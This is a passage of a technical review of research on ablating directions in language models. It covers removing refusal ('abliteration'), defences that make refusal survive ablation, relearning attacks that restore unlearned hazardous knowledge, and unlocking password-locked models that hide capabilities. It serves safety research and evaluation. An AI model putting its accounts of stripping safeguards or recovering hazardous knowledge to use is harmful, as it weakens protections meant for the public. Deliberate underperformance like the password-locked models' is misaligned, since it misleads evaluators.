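Ablation sets the component along r to zero, which may be far from its normal value. In the example, the average ordinary state (1, 1) has a component of 1.4 along r. Ablation moves this state to (0.16, −0.12), although the behaviour was absent from it. The later layers receive states unlike those they received in training.

Marshall and colleagues therefore measure the component from the average ordinary state instead of from zero:

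x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·μ₀)

This is an affine edit, meaning a linear edit plus a constant. It moves (4, 5) to (1, 1) and leaves (1, 1) where it was. On a recurrent language model from the RWKV family, plain ablation produced strings of unrelated characters, while the affine version produced coherent text. The constant is the same for every state, so adding it doesn't change the difference between the group means. It makes the edit less damaging, but the behaviour is as easy to read from the states as it is after plain ablation.

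*Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) derives the exact damage from ablating r after the last layer. The ablation adds a fixed pattern to the scores of all possible next tokens, scaled in proportion to the cosine between the state and r. States at this layer cluster around a common direction, far from zero. If r overlaps with that direction, the ablation raises the scores of the same few tokens on ordinary text too. A large enough increase makes the model repeat itself, as Gemma-2-9B did on half of the test prompts.

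Their remedy is to remove from r its overlap with the average ordinary state, then ablate what remains. This cut the rate of such collapse on that model from 50% to 1%. On models with a large overlap, it also left 39 to 46 percentage points more harmless answers unchanged than the affine correction did.

But this remedy loses the linear guarantee because it leaves the overlapping part of the difference in place. On Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine between r and the average ordinary state was 0.44, so 44% of the difference's length would remain. The affine correction is better for a developer who wants the behaviour to be unreadable, while one who mainly wants to preserve ordinary answers might prefer Dang and Ngo's version.

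However, plain ablation often does little harm. On the largest model of each family that Arditi and colleagues tested, scores on three general exams changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) found more variation among public tools that make this kind of edit. Accuracy on school mathematics problems changed by between +1.5 and −18.8 points, depending on the tool and model.

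### When the information or the behaviour is gone

The state holds no information about a behaviour only if the two are statistically independent, meaning that every possible state is equally likely with and without the behaviour. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses this as its standard for perfect protection, because no method of reading the state could then detect the behaviour better than chance.

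A projection alone doesn't achieve this. In the worked example, W' still maps the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) to opposite outputs, (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Neither output has a component along r, but any reader can tell them apart by their components perpendicular to r.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a concept became steadily harder to recover as its method removed more dimensions. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, recovered protected properties from vectors that earlier nonlinear methods had edited. Their own method gradually reduces the vectors' statistical dependence on those properties, and they track how much useful information is lost. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can prevent recovery in general without damaging the vectors, because a property could be encoded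 as if encrypted.

Even full independence would apply only to the states at the point of the edit. Weights earlier in the model could still compute the information, and someone who can edit the model could route the result around the projection.

Projecting out a direction does not guarantee that the behaviour is gone, which can only be checked in the model's output. *From Behavior to Mechanism* ablated its fitted direction at every layer, and the behaviour survived in 9 of 50 completions on one test split and 5 of 50 on the other. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of most completions but preserved the behaviour, so the behaviour did depend mostly on the fitted direction.

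A direction that separates two groups of prompts well may be a poor one to ablate. Among the directions that Dang and Ngo tested, the one that best separated the groups had the least effect on behaviour. In preliminary experiments by Marshall and colleagues, replacing their projection with LEACE did not improve control over refusal and often made it worse.

Behaviour can also return while the projection stays in place. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from vectors of short biographies, which a linear classifier then used to predict each person's profession. The erasure reduced the average gap in the classifier's accuracy between men and women in the same profession from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained only the classifier on the edited vectors, it learned to use the information that was left, and the gap rose again to 0.158.

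## Does a behaviour survive along other directions after ablation?

Most evidence about what survives an ablation comes from studies of refusal. The roles are reversed in these studies, because refusal is a safeguard that the attacker ablates and the developer wants to keep. The studies show how much a behaviour depends on one direction. If refusal can survive ablation of its direction, a harmful behaviour might also survive a developer's ablation. The studies are less informative about recovery, because most measure how much refusal is left and don't try to restore what was lost.

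Arditi and colleagues began this work by ablating refusal in 13 chat models. Some refusals usually remain after such an edit. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues repeated the edit on three small models and asked them 550 harmful questions (*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, 2025). ("Abliteration" is practitioners' name for ablating refusal in the weights.) The refusal rate fell from 100% to 20.7% on Llama-2-7B, from 93.1% to 15.1% on a 3B Qwen2.5 model, and from 93.8% to 13.6% on a 1.5B one. The remaining refusals may depend on other directions, but an imprecise estimate of the main direction could also explain them.

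### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for cones of refusal directions. A cone contains all the directions formed by adding non-negative multiples of a few perpendicular vectors. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how well ablating each one bypassed refusal. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal.

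The experiment measured the effect of ablating single directions, and those ablations worked, so it does not show that refusal would survive the loss of one direction. A toy model shows how refusal can have two dimensions and still stop when one direction is ablated. Suppose a harmful request puts a two-entry state at (3, 3), a harmless one puts it at (0, 0), and the model refuses if the entries add up to more than 4. Ablating the first entry leaves (0, 3), and ablating the second leaves (3, 0). Either way the sum is 3, so the model complies. It also complies if any direction between the two is ablated.

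An attacker can still recover the behaviour through the second dimension. Adding 2 to the second entry of (0, 3) brings the sum to 5, and the behaviour returns even though the first direction is still ablated.

A single projection can fail when different prompts use different directions. Suppose requests about fraud put the state at (6, 0) and requests about weapons put it at (0, 6). The difference of means is then (3, 3), and projecting it out has these effects:

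| Request | State before | State after | Refusal if the entries add up to more than 4 | Refusal if either entry is above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | (6, 0) | (3, −3) | Stops | Survives |
| Weapons | (0, 6) | (−3, 3) | Stops | Survives |

One projection is enough if later layers respond only to the component along the ablated direction, but not if they also respond to other components that still differ between the two kinds of prompt. The states are the same in both cases.

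Self-organising maps can find such separate directions. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) fits a grid of vectors to the internal states for harmful prompts, so that the vectors settle in different regions. Each vector gives its own refusal direction. With one vector, the method reduces to the usual average. In the toy example, the method could find (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately, and ablating both would stop refusal under either rule. Piras and colleagues report that ablating several of these directions suppressed refusal better than ablating one.

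Other work suggests that the extra directions matter less than you might expect from how many there are. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction affected how the model refused more than whether it refused.

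### Older and newer models

A developer of ablation tools has reported that ablating a direction works poorly on the latest models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on an older and a newer release from each of four model families, with 22 to 32 billion parameters. Young gave each of four kinds of edit the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how far it could change the model's output on harmless prompts. An automatic judge then counted refusals across 972 harmful prompts. The last column shows the lowest refusal rate after any of the four kinds of edit.

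| Model | Unedited | One mean-difference direction ablated | Most effective edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (older) | 76.8% | 47.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (newer) | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B (older) | 88.3% | 73.8% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B (newer) | 89.3% | 90.1% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B (older) | 83.2% | 33.5% | 3.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (newer) | 84.1% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 (older) | 55.7% | 32.8% | 3.7% |
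| Mistral-Small-3.2 (newer) | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% |

Refusal often survived the simplest ablation, but the most effective edit removed much more of it. On Gemma-4-31B, the simple ablation failed completely, while another edit removed almost all refusal. Testing only the simple ablation would have made refusal seem very robust.

Refusal that survives ablation is not always evidence that other directions carry it. On Qwen2.5-32B, ablating several directions from a self-organising map left refusal at 42.7%, hardly less than ablating one. Changing how a direction is removed from the weights, without adding more directions, left it at 3.9%.

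The results for Olmo-3.1-32B fit better with the idea that refusal lies along several directions. The model still refused at least 65% of prompts after each of the two single-direction edits, 41.7% after an edit along several directions, and 10.8% after an optimised edit of rank 50 in each targeted matrix. But Young did not measure how many dimensions refusal occupied, and the edits differed in more than rank.

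In all eight models, ablating several directions reduced refusal more than ablating the mean difference did, by 5 to 36 percentage points depending on the model. This supports Piras and colleagues.

The model's architecture can also restore part of an ablated direction. Some models rescale a layer's output before adding it to the state. In the previous section's example, r was (0.6, 0.8) and the edited matrix gave the output (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. If the learned scaling factors are 1 and 2, the output becomes (0.8, −1.2), and its component along r is 0.6·0.8 − 0.8·1.2 = −0.48. In such a model, the weight edit is not equivalent to a hook that ablates the state itself.

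The four Gemma and OLMo models in Young's study have this kind of rescaling. Correcting one of the edits for the rescaling lowered refusal by 3 to 20 points on all four models. On Gemma-4-31B, it also lowered average accuracy on capability tests by 21 points. A developer who overlooks the rescaling when ablating a harmful behaviour in such a model's weights could leave part of the behaviour in place.

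The newer releases were not consistently harder to edit. Averaged over the three direction-based edits, the newer OLMo model kept 36.9 points more refusal than the older one. The differences were 10.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for Gemma and −1.2 for Mistral. When Young repeated the searches on a pair of smaller models with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by up to 25.2. Only the OLMo difference clearly exceeds this variation.

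Refusal that survives Young's limited search may not survive a longer or better one. Publicly released edits by other people left only 1.4% refusal on Qwen3.8-27B and 0.7% on Olmo-3.1-32B, far below Young's best results for those models.

A poor estimate of the direction can also make a behaviour look robust. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, compared two ways of choosing the harmless prompts used for the estimate. With general harmless prompts, ablation stopped all ten test refusals on a 2-billion-parameter model. With harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones, at least nine of the ten refusals remained. This is a small test on one model, but both cases used the same model and behaviour, so the difference came from the estimate.

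### Detecting harm and refusing it

A model that has stopped refusing may still represent the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that researchers can change one without the other. By this account, the refusal direction mainly reflects the act of refusing rather than the model's assessment of the request.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found a similar split without ablating anything. They gave eight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the model could carry out the request by calling software tools. Refusal rates were 16 to 84 percentage points lower with tools, falling from 94.1% to 9.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. But harmfulness was still easy to read from the models'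 internal states in both settings. Tools mainly raised the level of harmfulness at which a model refused.

Conversation and tool use also depended on partly different neurons. In all seven models where the team tested this, the representation of harm in each setting weakened more when they disabled the neurons most active in that setting than when they disabled those most active in the other. The team then ablated directions at gradually increasing strength. Wherever they could compare the two settings, refusal broke at a lower strength in tool use than in conversation.

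These results suggest two risks for a developer who ablates a harmful behaviour. The ablation may stop the behaviour from appearing but leave the earlier steps that lead to it, which an attacker could reconnect to the output. It may also work better in one setting than in another, so a developer who estimates the direction from conversations would also need to test the edited model when it uses tools.

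### Training refusal to survive ablation

Developers of open models have tried to make refusal harder to ablate. Their experiments test whether the way a model learns a behaviour affects how many directions carry it.

Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that ablation works because ordinary refusals are short and alike, which gives them a concentrated internal signal. They fine-tuned their three models on 5,711 ordinary examples and 4,289 harmful requests with longer answers. Each longer answer gave a neutral overview of the topic, then refused and explained why. They then estimated a new direction from each fine-tuned model and ablated that direction.

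| Model | Ordinary refusals: before → after ablation | Extended refusals: before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The ordinary models lost about 80 points and the fine-tuned ones at most 9. The internal states are consistent with the explanation: ablation reduced the distance between the average states for harmful and harmless prompts by 26% to 38% in the ordinary models, but only by 10% to 18% in the fine-tuned ones. Ablation also did more damage to the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B's accuracy on a general exam fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, while the ordinary version's fell by less than a point.

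The ordinary models did not get extra training on short refusals, so some of the benefit may come from training to refuse thousands more requests, whatever the form of the answer. Another limitation is that the attack removed only one direction at a time. Young cites another study that supports the explanation. In that study, more varied refusal openings made it harder to ablate refusal with one vector in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

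If this explanation is right, a harmful behaviour could also become hard to ablate by accident. Giving reckless advice in many forms might have a less concentrated signal than a behaviour that always begins with the same phrase, but no one seems to have tested this.

Later attacks are a harder test for such defences. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four attacks that edit weights and one that starts the model's reply with an agreeable phrase. It listed extended refusal among earlier defences but did not retest it, so it remains unknown how well extended refusal holds up against stronger attacks.

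Their own defence, INSEP, trains a model so that the usual estimate of the refusal direction carries little information. For harmful prompts U and harmless prompts S, it measures how well the component p along the estimated direction separates them:

d = (mean of p over U − mean of p over S)² / (variance of p over U + variance of p over S)

If the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 2, d is 16/4 = 4. If training moves the means to 1.2 and 1 and the variances stay the same, d falls to 0.01. Other terms in the loss keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so refusal has to depend on something that the difference of means does not capture.

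The next table shows results averaged over the models. Harm measures, from 0 to 1, how far the attacked model complied with harmful requests. The overall score (higher is better) combines low harm across all five attacks, coherent and direct answers, few refusals of harmless requests, and accuracy on a general exam.

| Defence | What it trains the model to do | Harm: one direction | Harm: several directions | Harm: automated search | Overall score |
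|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| INSEP | Hide the difference of means | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| RR | Redirect internal states for harmful content | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| ART | Refuse after ablation of the estimated direction | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| LAT | Resist disturbances of the internal state | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Booster | Resist harmful fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
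| ReFAT | Refuse after ablation of the estimated direction | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| AMRA | Replace the refusal signal with random substitutes | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

Harm scores alone can be misleading because a broken model also does little harm. AMRA had low harm scores, but only 17% of the answers from one Gemma model treated with it addressed the question. A small Llama model treated with LAT refused 86% of harmless requests.

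ReFAT did worse than no defence, although its developers had used it to reduce the attack's success rate from 53% to 10% on Llama-3-8B. Brugere and colleagues retrained ReFAT on other models with its published settings, so the earlier result may be specific to the model or the settings. Except for INSEP, an automated search over many ablations was on average at least as harmful as the simple one, and often much more harmful. A behaviour's survival in one ablation test is therefore weak evidence that it would survive others.

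INSEP gives another example of a direction that separates two groups of prompts well but is a poor choice for ablation. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one along the usual direction 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% after, where chance is 50%. A different direction, which also accounts for how the activation entries vary together, still separated the prompts 99.9% of the time after training. But ablating it raised harm only to 0.036, about the same as the 0.032 from ablating the usual direction. This second direction already separated the prompts at the first layer of the original model, so it probably reflects what the prompts are about.

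Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients to search ordinary models for a new refusal direction, but Brugere and colleagues did not try this attack on the defended model. An attacker who estimated the direction at any of the last five token positions did better against INSEP, with a worst-case harm of 0.33. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced this to 0.13. Spreading a behaviour out can protect it from projection without protecting it from further training. On the small Llama model, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning brought the harm score under every defence to within 0.07 of the undefended model's 0.73.

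### Projecting out what unlearning added

In some unlearning experiments, developers suppress harmful knowledge and attackers try to get it back, so the roles are no longer reversed. Representation misdirection is an unlearning method that trains a model to move its internal states on hazardous text away from their usual values. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested two versions. In the first, the training target is the original state plus a large multiple of a chosen unit vector v:

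x_target = x + c·v

If an attacker projects v out of the target x + cv, the result is x − v(v·x), whatever the value of c. For example, if x = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and c = 14, the target is (17, 4), and projecting out v gives (0, 4). Ablation removes the component that the developer added to block the knowledge, so the attacker gets back all of the original state except its component along v.

Dang and colleagues tried this on Zephyr-7B, which originally answered 63.9% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. They estimated the direction to remove by comparing the average states of the unlearned and original models. For comparison, they also searched for a text prefix that would bring the knowledge back. The table shows accuracy in percent; guessing gives 25%.

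| Vector used in unlearning | After unlearning | With optimised text prefix | After projecting out the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, added | 26.8 | 30.1 | 62.8 |
| Truthfulness, added | 29.7 | 33.1 | 62.8 |
| Positive sentiment, added | 26.5 | 26.3 | 63.8 |
| Refusal, added | 26.2 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| Truthfulness, subtracted | 39.8 | 44.4 | 54.4 |
| Positive sentiment, subtracted | 38.8 | 42.4 | 50.7 |
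| Refusal, subtracted | 48.3 | 39.0 | 60.6 |

When unlearning had added a vector, one projection restored almost all the lost accuracy. The model can't have learned the answers from the attack, which involved no training, and one direction can't store the answers to over a thousand questions. A direction estimated from cybersecurity text restored biology accuracy just as well, to between 62.1% and 64.1%. The knowledge was still in the weights, as it is in the many unlearned models that recover their knowledge after a little fine-tuning.

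The text prefix recovered much less, except when the added vector was the refusal vector. Finding the prefix also required access to the weights. An attacker who can only send text would therefore be much less likely to recover the knowledge from these models than someone who can edit them.

The attacker in this experiment also had the original model, which already answers the questions, so the attack would be unnecessary in practice. The result is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but it doesn't show how well someone with only the unlearned model could estimate the direction.

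The last three rows come from the second version, which Dang and colleagues call representational ablation. Its training target is

x_target = x − c(v·x)v

Setting c = 1 would give ordinary directional ablation, but the three vectors in the table use values of c between 40 and 120. With c = 50, v = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the target is (−147, 4), which has a large negative component along v. Projecting out the direction recovered about half to four fifths of the lost accuracy. This does not test whether an attacker can undo ordinary ablation, which leaves no large added component to remove.

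### Ablating misalignment

The closest match to a developer ablating a harmful behaviour comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which Soligo and colleagues (2025) ablated misalignment directions in narrowly fine-tuned models. Later work supports the idea that such models share some internal structure. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) estimated a misalignment direction in each of several fine-tuned models and traced which attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) contributed to it. Three of the five highest-ranked head locations were the same in every model.

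A developer could estimate a shared direction once and apply it to other models, but an attacker could equally estimate it from a misaligned model and add it back to one from which the developer had ablated it. No one seems to have published a test of this attack, or measured how much effort it takes to restore misalignment after an ablation like that of Soligo and colleagues.

The closest available evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Nadaf looked for activation directions that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in internal states reflected the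 described speaker. Nadaf kept four directions for each of four unrelated topics, and the four sets overlapped far more than random sets would.

Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning produced a misalignment rate of 27.7%, but the rate was 0.0% when Nadaf projected the directions out of the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning. Projecting out the same number of random directions made no difference.

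Editing the weights after fine-tuning was much less effective. The tendency towards misalignment remained after all three such edits that Nadaf tried. In the clearest case, it returned at the same threshold as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the internal structure that carried it re-formed within the directions the edit had cleared. The model could rebuild the old directions, so the behaviour did not need other directions to survive.

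The timing of the projection may explain the difference. Projecting during training prevents the model from learning to use those directions, while editing the weights afterwards leaves other weights that support the behaviour. But preventing misalignment by projecting during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it would not suit a developer who wants to keep that behaviour for trusted users. All these results come from one model.

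Misalignment may also be a less stable target than refusal. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. A few aligned examples at first seemed enough to remove it, but after the researchers standardised those features without changing the examples' meaning, models could become misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. The models' internal states drifted back and forth during training, whether they were becoming more or less aligned, so a direction estimated at one stage may be the wrong one to ablate later.

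## How little training restores an unlearned or locked ability?

An attacker who can train the model doesn't need to search for an input vector or estimate a direction. A relearning attack is brief fine-tuning meant to restore unlearned knowledge. In published tests, fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten text restored most of the lost accuracy, and training on a single good answer often unlocked most of a hidden skill.

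The amount of training needed depends largely on the attacker's data. An attacker may have some of the text that the developer made the model unlearn, public text on a related subject, or only unrelated text. Text that overlaps more with the missing knowledge usually restores the ability faster, but the recovery is then weaker evidence that the model still stored the knowledge, because the model could have learned it from the attacker's text.

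### Recovering a name that the data leave out

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, designed an early test around this problem. Their attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model, on their own hardware or through a company's fine-tuning service, but has neither the original model nor the complete forgotten text. The researchers pick a keyword, put every passage of the forgotten text that contains it into the test set, and let the attacker train only on samples from the rest.

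In one experiment, the team used gradient ascent to unlearn 200 questions and answers about ten of TOFU's invented authors from Phi-1.5, a small model. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the targeted text less likely. The keywords were book titles. For one author, the only book the attack data mentioned was "Promise by the Seine". When asked to continue a list of this author's famous books, the unlearned model wrote "Tensor Law", and the relearned model wrote the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan". That book exists only in the benchmark and the attack data did not name it, so the weights must have kept the title.

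In the other experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and related discussions, then trained it on alternative answers to make it unlearn them. The attack data left out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". After training on sentences about the other characters, the model could name Hermione Granger again.

In both experiments, the attack recovered the keyword more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been shallow. It worked less well on models that had been unlearned for longer. On TOFU, success also fell when relearning continued past 40 steps, possibly because the model began to fit the attack data, which never contain the keyword.

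### Related text and unrelated text

An attacker may not have any of the forgotten text, so Hu and colleagues used public articles to try to restore knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They chose 15 questions from the WMDP test, found articles related to each and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from them. They checked that these paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. In one example, an automatic judge scored the original model's answer 8, the unlearned model's 1 and the relearned model's 8. The judge rated the answer's relevance to the question, so this example does not show that the recovered answer was correct.

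Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared the three sources of data directly. They used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, forget research abstracts and code over 100 consecutive requests. Accuracy on the forgotten texts fell from 78.9% to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on varying amounts of data, measured as a share of the forgotten set's size. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten texts afterwards, in percent.

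| Amount of data | Forgotten texts | Retained texts | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

"Retained texts" are texts of the same kind that the developer wanted the model to keep. The attack did slightly better with a tenth of the forgotten set than with ten times as much unrelated text. But the unrelated text, which contained none of the forgotten documents, still restored most of the accuracy.

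Part of that recovery was probably general, because this kind of unlearning also damages the model's handling of texts it was supposed to keep. Training on any coherent text may therefore repair abilities that the model also needs for the forgotten documents. The experiment with invented book titles is better evidence that particular facts survived the unlearning.

Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that how well related data restores an ability may depend more on similar sentence structure than on a shared subject. If so, a fine-tuning service that screens customers' data for dangerous topics could miss data that restores the ability.

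The team also tried to recover the forgotten texts from the same model without training it. They quantised the model, storing each weight in only four bits. Other researchers have found that quantisation can undo unlearning, perhaps because rounding erases small changes to the weights. The team then tried paraphrased inputs, a jailbreak prompt and five examples from the forgotten set placed before the input.

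| Recovery attempt | Accuracy on forgotten texts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 0.00% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Paraphrased inputs | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak prompt | 0.03% |
| Relearning | 78.21% |

Relearning brought the model to within one percentage point of its original 78.90%, and no other method had any effect. However, the other methods' failure is a poor guide to how well prompts work on unlearned models in general. Even with slightly gentler settings, the same unlearning method cut accuracy on the retained texts from 65.5% to 6.2%. A model that damaged can hardly process any prompt, and Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to this damage. A model with a deleted control token still works normally, and typed prompts recovered reckless advice from two of the three NIP models.

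### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

To classify such results, Xu and colleagues compare accuracy at three points: before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. For any set of texts, they define

Δ_unlearn = accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after unlearning

Δ_relearn = accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after relearning

Forgetting is reversible if Δ_relearn is close to zero on the forgotten texts, and irreversible if it stays large. It is catastrophic if Δ_unlearn is large on the retained texts as well as the forgotten ones. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic, so that the model permanently loses the chosen knowledge and keeps the rest.

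The next table shows Yi-6B's accuracy in percent after unlearning → after relearning on the forgotten texts. The team unlearned the model with gradient ascent at three learning rates (which set the size of each training step), again with 100 requests.

| Learning rate | Forgotten texts | Retained texts | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | 39.6 |
| 3 millionths | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 12.3 → 39.9 |
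| 5 millionths | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 0.0 → 39.9 |
| 30 millionths | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

At a learning rate of 5 millionths, unlearning cut the model's score on the forgotten texts from 78.9 to 9.1, and relearning raised it to 80.0, so the forgetting was reversible. It was also catastrophic, because the model lost 59.3 points on the retained texts. At 30 millionths, relearning hardly helped, but the unlearning had ruined the whole model. The model scored zero on mathematics after unlearning at either rate, so that test could not show, before relearning, which of the two would recover.

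Single requests did much less damage, lowering accuracy on the retained texts by 2% to 5%, but relearning often brought accuracy on the forgotten texts back to about 77%. Four other unlearning methods resisted relearning somewhat better at 30 millionths, where accuracy on the forgotten texts recovered to between 41.2% and 61.3%. At 5 millionths, it returned to between 72.1% and 79.1%.

Xu and colleagues looked for an internal measure that predicts whether forgetting is reversible. At each layer, they found the two directions along which the original model's states vary most and measured how far the average state had moved in that plane. They then averaged this distance over the layers. On Yi-6B, the distance was about 10 or 12 after the two gentler treatments and about 133 after the harshest. But the scale differs between models. One unlearned Yi-6B model recovered almost completely from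 a distance of 31.7, while a Llama-3-8B model at 33.9 did not recover at all. A developer would therefore have to run relearning attacks on each model to calibrate the measure.

Unlearning appeared irreversible and non-catastrophic in one case, which used a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten texts was 37.8% after unlearning and 46.9% after relearning, while accuracy on the retained texts fell about 10 points and then recovered a few. But the relearning data contained none of the forgotten texts, whereas in the main experiments a tenth of the forgotten set was enough to restore performance.

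"Irreversible" here also means irreversible within a fixed budget, because the relearning data was never larger than the forgotten text. An attacker with more data or more time might succeed.

### A method that resists prompts but not training

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, tried to make unlearning more stable. Their method trains a LoRA adapter and alternates between repairing the model on retained text and making it less certain about the forgotten text. For each token of the forgotten text, the loss is

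max(0, τ · log V − H)

H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures its uncertainty, V is the vocabulary size, and log V is the highest possible entropy. τ is 0.7. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss reaches zero when the model is as uncertain as an even choice among about 3,800 tokens. After that, this loss stops changing the model's prediction for that token, which limits the damage to the rest of the model.

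BLADE resisted prompt attacks well. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned some of TOFU's authors, jailbreak prompts succeeded on 2% to 3% of questions. Suffixes found by gradient search succeeded on at most 8%, though that test had only 25 questions.

The unlearning method did badly against relearning. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models for one pass over the forgotten set, then measured an overall score that combines general usefulness with low recall of the forgotten answers. The score usually started between 0.80 and 0.85 and fell by 69% on average, to about 0.25. The score for a rival method, PDU, fell by 61%. These results come from single runs, and the attack data contained the answers, so some of the drop may reflect new learning rather than recovery of the old answers.

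The team's explanation is that BLADE moves the weights just far enough to hide the forgotten text, leaving no safety margin. The loss is designed to stop at that point. The adapter is another weakness because switching it off restores the original model. The team lists this as a convenience for developers, but anyone who obtains the adapter as a separate file could also switch it off, without any training.

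### Unlocking password-locked models

The closest published tests to a training attack on a behaviour behind a control token use password-locked models. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. The aim was to check whether safety evaluators could find abilities that a model hides.

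To create a password-locked model, researchers train a capable model to give strong answers when a problem includes the password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. They then fine-tune the locked model without the password and measure how much of the strong performance returns.

The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the main tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, but MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. MMLU's one-letter answers carry much less information about how to behave than complete solutions do, and a model can memorise them more easily.

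The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, made the locked model better than Llama-7B but often left it far below its performance with the password. When the task was explaining errors in code, even training on the reference answers left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them well. Training on answers in the style of the locked model's own strong answers closed the gap on every task.

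The unlocking also spread beyond the training problems. Fine-tuning on 512 problems from one branch or difficulty level of mathematics worked as well as fine-tuning on a mixture. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, training on one usually unlocked the other, even when each had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Transfer on MMLU varied by subject. Training on a kind of problem absent from the locking data was not very effective, so an attacker seems to need examples from within the locked range.

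### When reinforcement learning fails

Reinforcement learning suits an attacker who can recognise a good answer but not write one, because it needs only a way to score the model's own answers. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers, fine-tuned it on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and explaining errors, provided the locked model's weak answers were good enough to start with.

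Reinforcement learning did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model so poor that the imitator rarely found a correct solution. It failed completely when the locked model had learned to output random tokens. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. If one answer in 100 is correct, 640 attempts should produce about six correct answers. At a rate of one in a million, the chance of finding even one in the same number of attempts is about 0.06%.

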